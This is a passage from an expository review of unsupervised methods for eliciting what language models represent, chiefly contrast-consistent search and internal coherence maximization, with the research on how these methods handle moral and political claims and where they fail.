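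CCS answers "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. In the first example, the average is 0.85. However, swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that assigns 1 to every false statement fits as well as one that assigns 1 to every true statement. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels.

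"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The tasks were to classify reviews by sentiment and texts by topic, decide whether one sentence follows from another, choose a story's ending, answer questions about a passage, and apply common sense about physical objects. None of the tasks was moral or political, and the paper limits the method to questions with "a well-defined answer". CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on labels. These averages exclude one model, which had already been trained on most of the datasets.

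Prompts designed to make the models answer wrongly lowered the accuracy of their own answers by up to 9.5 percent but did not make CCS less accurate. This result is more encouraging for moral questions. If the same happened with them, and we knew what the probe measured, we could compare what an assistant says about euthanasia with a probe's output that its training in polite conversation had not affected.

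### A partisan probe with no loss

Suppose a researcher applies CCS to four political questions. One possible probe assigns 1 to the answer American liberals usually give and 0 to the conservative answer. Another does the reverse.

| Question | Liberal probe: yes, no | Conservative probe: yes, no | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the state raise the minimum wage? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
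| Should abortion be legal? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Should the state cut taxes on the rich? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Should the state loosen gun laws? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

On the minimum wage, the liberal probe's loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0. The conservative probe's loss is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0. Both probes fit perfectly, although they disagree about every question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is true in general. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, even at random. The probe that says "yes" to one group and "no" to the other, with complete confidence, has a loss of zero. There are 16 ways to answer the four questions in the table, and the loss can't distinguish between them. Their second theorem covers probes that do not fit perfectly. Any such probe has a counterpart with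 exactly the same loss that gives whatever answers we like. (It uses a version of the loss that they corrected to remove a bias towards low probabilities.)

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would produce them. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the activations, and random groupings of questions usually can't be read from such a sum. In practice, then, CCS depends on which of the available features its training is most likely to find, which is often a salient feature, meaning one the model represents strongly. Truth may be salient when the questions are about cats, but we need experiments to find out whether it is salient when they are about taxes.

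Deciding which way round to read the probe is also harder for political questions, because we can't look up a few answers as we could for factual ones. Reversing the liberal probe gives the conservative one, so choosing between them means deciding which side is right, which is what we wanted to learn. Conjunctions wouldn't help us choose. Burns and colleagues suggest that they could in principle settle the choice without labels, because "A and B" is true only if both A and B are, but liberals and conservatives alike accept "A and B" only if they accept both parts.

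### What the probes learned

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS finds irrelevant features when they are salient enough. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Without these words, the probes classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with perfect accuracy.

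To do this, a probe had to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Both versions of a prompt contained the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same number and have a high loss. Political allegiance is an easier feature for CCS to find, because it changes whenever the answer does. If "yes" to a higher minimum wage is the liberal answer and "no" is the conservative one, a probe that detects liberal answers gives the two versions opposite numbers.

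Opinions had much the same effect as random words. When the prompt said that a character called Alice thought a review was positive or negative, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Another experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's view of the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but on new texts about companies, almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics.

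These results suggest that a probe may find the opinion of someone the model represents, and Farquhar and colleagues expect methods after CCS to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing "the beliefs of different political groups", among many others. Each group's beliefs are roughly consistent, so more consistency tests may not exclude them. The problem could be worse in more capable models, which can presumably represent more points of view in more detail.

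Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most and makes no use of logic. When they applied PCA to the differences between the yes and no activations, it gave answers similar to those of CCS, and the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The results of CCS therefore seem to come mostly from using pairs, and little from requiring that probabilities add up to 1. This makes it hard to attribute the successes of CCS to the logical consistency of true statements.

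CCS can fail even without a distracting opinion in the prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested it on simple statements about science and companies, together with their negations, using a 33-billion-parameter model. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, and 50 is the lowest possible score when the probe's answers can be flipped. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mainly learned to detect negation. Their average output was 0.97 or 0.99 for statements without "not" and 0.04 or 0.01 for statements with it, despite the normalization. A probe like this would accept both "lying is wrong" and "lying is fine", and reject the negation of each.

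Better training may fix this fault, but it would not stop properties such as popularity from passing a test of consistency. Levinstein and Herrmann show that being both true and commonly believed passes too, because every claim either has this combined property or lacks it:

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

On ordinary facts, this combined property nearly coincides with truth, so a benchmark would hardly reveal the difference. But suppose it is wrong to eat meat and most people deny it. A probe for the combined property would then reject "eating meat is wrong", which a probe for truth would accept. Labels don't solve this, because contested claims like this one have no settled answers to use as labels.

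### Tests on pleasant and harmful things

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) reports a surprisingly good result from an early test on the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS benchmark. This part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums. Freire, Tan and Emmons used PCA instead of CCS because the two perform similarly. They put each pair into a template such as "S is more pleasant than T", in both orders, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They used labels only to decide which end of PCA's main direction meant "more pleasant".

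With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction picked the right scenario 73.7 percent of the time. BERT-large, an older model, scored 74.6 percent after training on all the labelled examples. The 73.7 percent was the best result across 14 models and seven templates, so a researcher who had to choose a model and template without labelled examples should expect a lower score. Still, the result is far above chance and shows that what people find pleasant can be a salient feature of a model's activations.

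But the labels record which scenario a typical person from the United States would find more pleasant, which is closer to a descriptive claim about people than to a moral one. A utilitarian would need the further premise that we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible to conclude from these comparisons what we ought to do. The benchmark doesn't test that premise, so a Kantian could score just as well as a utilitarian.

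Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to statements more clearly about values. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, one statement was the exact negation of the other. To check whether a probe's readings for the two statements were consistent, they added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and calculated two scores from the four resulting probabilities.

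The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

If the probe assigns "yes" a probability of 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, and "no" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77, a strong contradiction. If the probabilities of "yes" are instead 0.92 and 0.14, the index falls to 0.20. The other score, polar consistency, compares agreeing with the safe statement to rejecting the harmful one. It is slightly above zero when the two match, and negative when the probe scores the safe statement higher under one ending and the harmful statement higher under the other.

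Neither score measures which statement the model accepts. In an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, a model that accepts the safe statement has a contradiction index of 0.17 and a polar consistency of 0.001. A model that accepts the harmful statement has 0.20 and 0.003, which is almost as good, so a model with consistently bigoted beliefs would also pass the test. To find out which statements a model accepts, the researchers also measured how accurately the probe separated harmful statements from safe ones, using their own labels.

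The 16 models tested had up to 9 billion parameters, and all were far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The probe was at least 75 percent accurate in 28 percent of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6 percent of the layers of smaller models. It was generally more accurate on models further trained to follow instructions than on base models.

Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with only 0.07 when they constructed the pairs differently. The word "not" appeared about equally often in harmful and safe statements, so a probe that detected only negation would have been right about 53 percent of the time. These checks are decent evidence that the better probes responded to what a sentence asserts and not just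 to its offensive vocabulary. They do not show whether the probes detected that prejudice is false, that it is harmful, or that most people who write about it condemn it. Nearly everyone who would label such statements agrees on the answer, so a probe that detected any one of these would get the same score.

### Politics against correctness

To tell truth and popularity apart, we need statements for which the two differ. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) takes this approach to truth and political leaning, using statements from PolitiFact, a website that checks politicians' claims. Each statement was labeled as factually correct or incorrect and as left- or right-leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated, so a method that sorted the statements by politics would do no better than chance at finding the correct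 ones.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open base model, each statement in two prompts, one about whether it was politically left-wing and the other about whether it was factually correct. They compared many methods, including CCS, PCA, and simply asking the model. They also trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would generalize to harder questions.

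When the prompt asked about politics, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When it asked about correctness, the answers still matched the political labels better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores from 128 or 256 directions instead of using only the main one. A researcher without labels would not have known which methods' answers matched the factual labels better.

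Some of the failure may be due to the model's ignorance. Many claims that PolitiFact checks depend on a particular statistic or voting record, which a model with 8 billion parameters may not know, while their political leaning is often obvious from the wording. A frontier model would know more of the facts, so it might represent correctness more prominently. This would help less with value claims, which facts alone may not settle.

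In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues tested several distracting features on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because the model represents a person's opinion more strongly than punctuation or tense. Text about morality and politics is full of people's opinions, so we should expect this distraction to be common there.

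The choice of training claims can also undermine CCS, through the normalization step. If every claim in the training set is true, then every yes version is true and every no version is false, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did considerably worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. Oddly, they did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect. Someone who collected an assistant's moral statements to check them might well end up with a mostly true set, and would have no labels to balance it with.

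Training on truth labels does not necessarily keep politics out either. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, on several popular datasets of true and false statements. They report that the resulting models tended to favour left-leaning political statements. The datasets may have contained some political content, or the models may have associated left-leaning language with the kinds of sources that supplied the true statements. Neither explanation would be a reason to think the left-leaning value claims were true. A probe trained on facts could learn the same association and apply it to claims about justice.

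### How confident the methods are about values

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could identify questions with no agreed answer. They mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had another model rewrite these claims so that nobody could objectively label them correct or incorrect. In their view, a good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. They ran this test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

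They measured success in two ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers only the mathematics. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relative confidence compares how widely the scores spread on mathematics and on politics. If G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P the set of scores on the political claims, and μ the average of each, it is

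½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the following examples, half of the mathematics scores are +1 and half are −1.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence on mathematics |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100 percent |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80 percent |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50 percent |
| All +2 | 33 percent |

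Some methods distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But no method that worked without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. If the two averages were equal, a figure below 60 percent would mean that scores on political claims spread at least 82 percent as widely as scores on mathematics, which would indicate almost as much confidence about gun rights as about arithmetic.

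The last row of the table shows that a low figure doesn't always mean a method is overconfident, though Canavan and colleagues describe the methods that way. If a method gives every political claim the same unusual score, it doesn't distinguish right claims from wrong ones, but its relative confidence is still low because the averages differ. This seems to be what happened with CCS, which separated the mathematics from the politics instead of true claims from false ones. Bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's earlier answers as examples for later ones, did well on the mathematics but was in fact overconfident about the politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text were unrealistically different, which made it easy for a method to sort them by source.

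A probe trained on labels, and taught to give 0.5 to political claims, did well on both measures. The activations therefore contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of question, but the methods without such labels did not use it correctly.

The test also assumes that a middling score is the right response to a value claim. This is sensible for gun rights, since a model has no settled answer. It would be wrong for "the law should permit slavery", which deserves a very low score unless no moral claims are true. A method that passed by giving every value claim 0.5 could not detect any moral falsehood. We would want a method that gives extreme scores to clear moral cases and middling scores to contested ones, but the dataset contains only contested cases.

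### Do probes for factual truth carry over to morality?

Using a probe trained on facts to check moral claims depends on the model representing truth the same way in both domains. Within factual domains, the prospects have improved since Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler designed the classifier in *Truth is Universal* to handle negated statements, and it distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that probes trained on simple statements can also work on harder multiple-choice questions. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a single direction in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, that perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements. On other statements, a single direction in each of 15 models reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00.

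Canavan and colleagues' probe for comparing numbers comes closest to a direct test on values, because they also applied it to the political value claims. Like the other methods, it had a relative confidence below 60 percent. The claims had no labels, so we can't say whether the probe's scores on them were accurate, but the scores were not what the researchers had hoped for.

Liga and colleagues' study of 14 models gives a clue about what might carry over. They took pairs of phrases in which one was more acceptable than the other and calculated the average difference in activations between the two. They did this separately for moral pairs, pairs that involved some other standard, and pairs they classed as descriptive. They then compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The moral direction had a cosine of 0.72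 to 0.94 with the direction for other standards and was nearly as close to the direction for descriptive pairs, at 0.62 to 0.88.

Liga and colleagues also calculated a combined direction from the moral pairs and the pairs with other standards, and added it to the activations while the models were running. In every model, this pushed the answers the same way for all three kinds of pair. The models therefore seem to use something general when they respond to moral content, which partly meets the standard of use. But the direction represents acceptability, and a phrase can be acceptable to most people without being morally right. If a probe trained on facts agreed with people's moral labels, we would have to check that it was not just detecting this general acceptability.

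It is also unclear whether a model's representations of different moral claims have much in common. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined six categories from moral foundations theory, the psychological theory that people's moral judgments draw on separate concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. For each category, a probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones on similar topics. The models were open base models with at most 7 billion parameters.

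The average cosine between the six probes was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. It would have been 1 if the models had a single direction for morality, and 0 if the categories were unrelated. Probes for a matched set of non-moral concepts averaged 0.013, so the moral categories did share something, but not much. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part might reflect how emotional the sentences were rather than their moral content.

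These probes detect whether a sentence is about morality, not whether its claim is right. "Stealing is fine" and "stealing is wrong" both concern morality, and the training did not require the probes to separate them. The same limit applies to another experiment, on sentences in which two moral concerns conflict, such as a nurse breaking hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probes distinguished these dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94 percent accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension but not a judgment that resolves it. However, a probe that only has to recognize dilemmas would not reveal such a judgment even if the model had made one.

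Finer moral distinctions are harder for probes to detect. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), researchers trained linear probes to predict a ten-number profile of how people categorize the moral content of a text. The best model's probe explained only 26 percent of the variation in the profiles, and 34 percent for care and harm, the concern it predicted best. That model had 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. A model could also store the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract by weighting and adding.

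At least for factual claims, a model can distinguish truth from what people used to believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models role-playing people from earlier eras. One probe learned to separate falsehoods that people of an era believed from claims that were false even by their standards. Its direction was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe, although the paper warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. A similar test could use moral beliefs that nearly everyone now rejects, such as slaveholders' view that some people are natural slaves. If a probe trained only on factual claims classed that view as false, and another probe classed it as a common belief of its time, that would be some evidence that the model does not simply equate moral truth with what its sources approved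 of.

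## Labels chosen because they predict one another

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has trouble with political claims because many irrelevant properties satisfy its one logical rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) partly to exclude these properties. ICM also requires the labels for a set of claims to predict one another. It uses the words a base model predicts rather than the model's activations.

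### The score and the search

Suppose a base model receives a long list of claims, each followed by "True" or "False", except that the last has no label yet. The probabilities it assigns to the two words show how well the other labels predict this one. ICM repeats this for every claim, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, multiplies the sum by a constant α, and subtracts the number of contradictions:

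α × [log P(label 1 | all other labels) + log P(label 2 | all other labels) + …] − contradictions

The researcher decides what counts as a contradiction. Wen and colleagues used simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. Without any rules, a search could score highly by giving every claim the same label, because "True" is easy to predict after a hundred other claims marked "True".

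Scoring every possible set of labels is infeasible, so ICM starts with about eight claims labelled at random and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may or may not have a label already.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
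4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually falls.

The last step comes from a technique called simulated annealing. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck with the first decent set of labels it finds. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2 percent chance after a thousand steps.

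### One pass over four moral claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, slightly reworded here. A unit test is a short program that checks whether other code works, and hacking one means passing it by cheating.

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than hacking unit tests.

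The rules are that claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. (This leaves no room for options that are equally harmful or on a par.)

Suppose the search starts with one random label, "True" for claim 1, which is wrong. It then picks claim 4. The only example in the prompt favours lying, but the model learned from a lot of text that treats cheating as harmful, so it labels claim 4 "True". It also labels claim 2 "True". This contradicts the label on claim 1, so the repair step compares two options: claim 1 true and claim 2 false, or the reverse. The reverse fits better with the label on claim 4, so the search changes claim 1 to "False". It then labels claim 3 "False". Wen and colleagues found similar robustness in a real test, where starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

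The next table compares four complete sets of labels, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms. The value of α is 50, as in most of Wen and colleagues' runs.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | 0 | −183.3 |
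| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The second row reverses every label in the first. CCS can't distinguish a set of labels from its reverse, but ICM can, because the model already associates "harmful" with lying more than with honesty. A researcher using ICM therefore doesn't need labels to decide whether to reverse the result, but which set ICM picks depends entirely on how people used the word "harmful" in the training text.

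With these numbers, labelling everything "True" gets the best score despite two contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, but the pair still lowers the score by only 2 points, about as much as reducing one label's probability from 0.94 to 0.90. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step. When they removed the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every item the same label on one task but rarely did so on another.

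### Truth, mathematics and poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks. In GSM8K, the task was to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca contains pairs of responses to a user, one of which is more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned a base model (trained it further) on the examples ICM had labeled, then measured its accuracy on new items. They used Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two benchmarks.

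| Benchmark | CCS probe | Fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Of the three datasets, Alpaca comes closest to a question of value, and ICM did better than human labels on it. However, each human training label came from one person, while the correct answers in the test were majority votes among four people. A method that predicts most people's preferences well can therefore do better than labels from individuals, who often disagree with the majority.

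Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which is no longer at the frontier. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

They also designed a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the "correct" answer. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a base model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

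Preferring every poem about the sun would have been perfectly consistent, and a simple rule could have predicted every label, but the search didn't find that rule. The same problem would arise for a moral truth that hardly any writer had noticed. If a common practice is wrong for a reason that nobody has written about, ICM would have no tendency to label it wrong, even if that label fitted well with the truth about everything else.

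### Simpler methods do nearly as well

It isn't clear how much of ICM's success comes from mutual predictability. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM's reported results with those of methods that need less compute, using the same benchmarks. A base model is more accurate with many correctly labelled examples in its prompt than it is unaided, and they measured how much of that gap each method closed.

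Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model the task and the form of an answer. Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples, closed 83 to 100 percent when combined with the consistency rules. Neither method searches for the most mutually predictable set of labels, although bootstrapping probably leads to such sets indirectly.

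Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 items. Someone with an answer key could stop the search at the peak, but someone using ICM on contested moral claims would not know that accuracy had started to fall. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model, and other groups have since used the method successfully.

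A more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule used the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if the benchmark listed both as correct or both as incorrect. For example, one question is about the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the benchmark lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as incorrect. A model that knows London is wrong then labels Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The 90.9 percent therefore probably overstates what ICM can do without labels.

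Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, provide evidence that coherence matters. They randomly altered labels that ICM had produced for survey questions so that the labels were less coherent but just as accurate. Examples with the altered labels made a model about eight points less accurate on new questions. This shows that a model learns more from coherent examples than from less coherent ones, but not that finding coherent examples requires ICM's computationally intensive search.

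### The fullest moral test

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to three moral benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

The first benchmark, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from earlier datasets. A typical item asks whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its creators describe it as a record of what the participants thought, not a standard of what is right. ICM is slow, so Alizadeh and colleagues used a random sample of 2,024 items. ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had done only slightly better than chance when asked directly.

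The second benchmark was ETHICS, whose utilitarian part Freire and colleagues had used. Its creators paid people in the United States, Canada and Britain to write short scenarios, had several others label each one, and kept only those with strong agreement, such as four votes out of five. They took longer cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and again kept only those on which voters largely agreed. Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 1,024 items from each of four parts.

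| Part of ETHICS | Example | Model | Base model asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is it clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat? | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Commonsense | | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Deontology and justice | Does cleaning your boss's house daily entitle you to a new car? | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58 | about 80 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant? | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
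| Utilitarianism | | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |

The utilitarian results may be weak because judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant helps little in judging the next pair. Knowing that a game of hide-and-seek was more fun when the brother giggled doesn't help anyone compare two toothbrushes. A few examples of wrongdoing, however, quickly establish what "clearly wrong" means. This explanation is likelier than the one Alizadeh and colleagues give, that consequences for many people are hard to weigh, because the items require only a judgment of pleasantness. If it is right, mutual predictability helps most where a single familiar concept covers all the items.

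The two benchmarks also overlap, because the Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS. Success on both is therefore weaker evidence than success on two independent benchmarks would be.

### Eight thousand statements about human rights

The third benchmark combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a right for a group. Averaged over the four models, the error rate was 11.97 percent for base models asked directly, 9.85 percent for their chat versions and 4.1 percent for ICM. The improvement was largest for groups defined by appearance, continent, race or wealth, and smallest for those defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

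Some of this apparently large reduction in prejudice may be real, but the benchmark also rewards giving every group the same answer, which ICM favours. Once a search has affirmed the right to education for a hundred groups, the most predictable label for the next group is to affirm it again. That label is also correct here, because the rights are universal. If a benchmark contained rights that only some groups should have, such as a right to vote that excludes small children, the same tendency could cause errors.

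Many of the statements are also descriptive. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" is reasonable as a moral claim but inaccurate as a description of what their government permits. A model's answer of "False" might therefore be accurate about the law, but the benchmark counts it as bias. Each statement has a second version with "should", and all models made fewer errors on those. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. The difference may also arise because "should" changes the question from what the law permits to what people are entitled to. The correct answer to every "should" version is "True", so a program that always printed "True" would get a perfect score on them.

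### Latent moral reasoning or a familiar consensus?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have "latent moral reasoning capacities" that ICM can bring out. The evidence strongly supports part of this conclusion. Whatever produced the high scores was already present after pretraining, because the models had no training on people's ratings of their answers and ICM used no moral labels. This is useful to anyone who wants a model to follow everyday norms, since collecting labels is expensive.

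It is less clear that ICM brought it out by making the labels coherent. Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with base and chat models asked directly, chat models given human-labelled examples, and models fine-tuned on human labels. They did not test bootstrapping or a base model given randomly labelled examples. Judging by their results elsewhere, those methods might have produced most of the same improvement.

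The term "reasoning" also goes beyond the evidence, since the models output "True" or "False" without giving reasons. The correct labels came from crowds, and at least in ETHICS, items on which people disagreed had been removed before the test. A model could score 96 percent by representing what most English-speaking annotators condemn and recognizing it in new cases. That is a real ability, but the score can't distinguish it from knowledge of what is wrong. The same limit applies to the phrase pairs that Liga and colleagues' annotators agreed on.

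The filter also makes ICM's consistency rules safer than they would be on contested questions. If four out of five annotators accept each of two claims, at least three must accept both, so the majority view of the pair is consistent. Narrower majorities can be inconsistent. A method that enforced consistency would then have to disagree with at least one label, which would lower its measured accuracy even if its answers were better.

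Moral evaluations of language models generally have this weakness. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 scored models by comparing their judgments with some reference, often a crowd's judgments. They argue that there is no moral ground truth outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex problems. Even if there is a correct answer about euthanasia, we can't learn it from a crowd's vote.

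Their other main objection is that the morally important facts have already been picked out in the scenarios, which they compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. The sentence about the dog mentions only the meat, its condition and whose dog it was. An assistant helping somebody clear out a fridge would have to notice the problem among fifty other details. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model gives verdicts within reasonable bounds, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. ICM could help test whether a model treats similar cases alike, but not whether it can justify its verdicts, since the only justification it gives for a label is that it fits the other labels.

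### The same search, different moral outlooks

To represent each group's views faithfully, Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM separately for 13 countries and for American Democrats, Republicans and independents, using survey questions and a description of the group. ICM's labels worked about as well as the group's real answers when given to Llama 3.1 70B as examples. With ICM's labels, the model predicted the most common answer in a political group 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent with real answers. For countries, the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 percent.

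This success counts against using coherence to detect false moral claims. The same algorithm and model produced one coherent set of answers when the prompt named Democrats and another when it named Republicans. Where the two sets contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the search found both by maximizing coherence.

The most coherent set of labels was also not always the most accurate account of a group's opinions. ICM did badly on Nigeria, which Mahbub and colleagues attribute to sparse or unrepresentative training text. Giving the model four real survey answers from Nigeria, on questions where it was least certain, raised its accuracy on new questions by 33 points but lowered the coherence score.

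Leaving groups out of the prompt doesn't make the result neutral. In the LessWrong discussion *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a commenter described trying the method informally on everyday moral dilemmas. When asked to explain its labels, the model described one set of choices as showing restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as showing assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. That is a sensible way to sort dilemmas, but it sorts them by temperament rather than by right and wrong. One anecdote is weak evidence, and models' explanations of their own labels can be unreliable, but this one fits Canavan and colleagues' finding that bootstrapping sorted politicians' statements by political leaning when the task was to sort them by accuracy.

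### What the texts of a slaveholding society would produce

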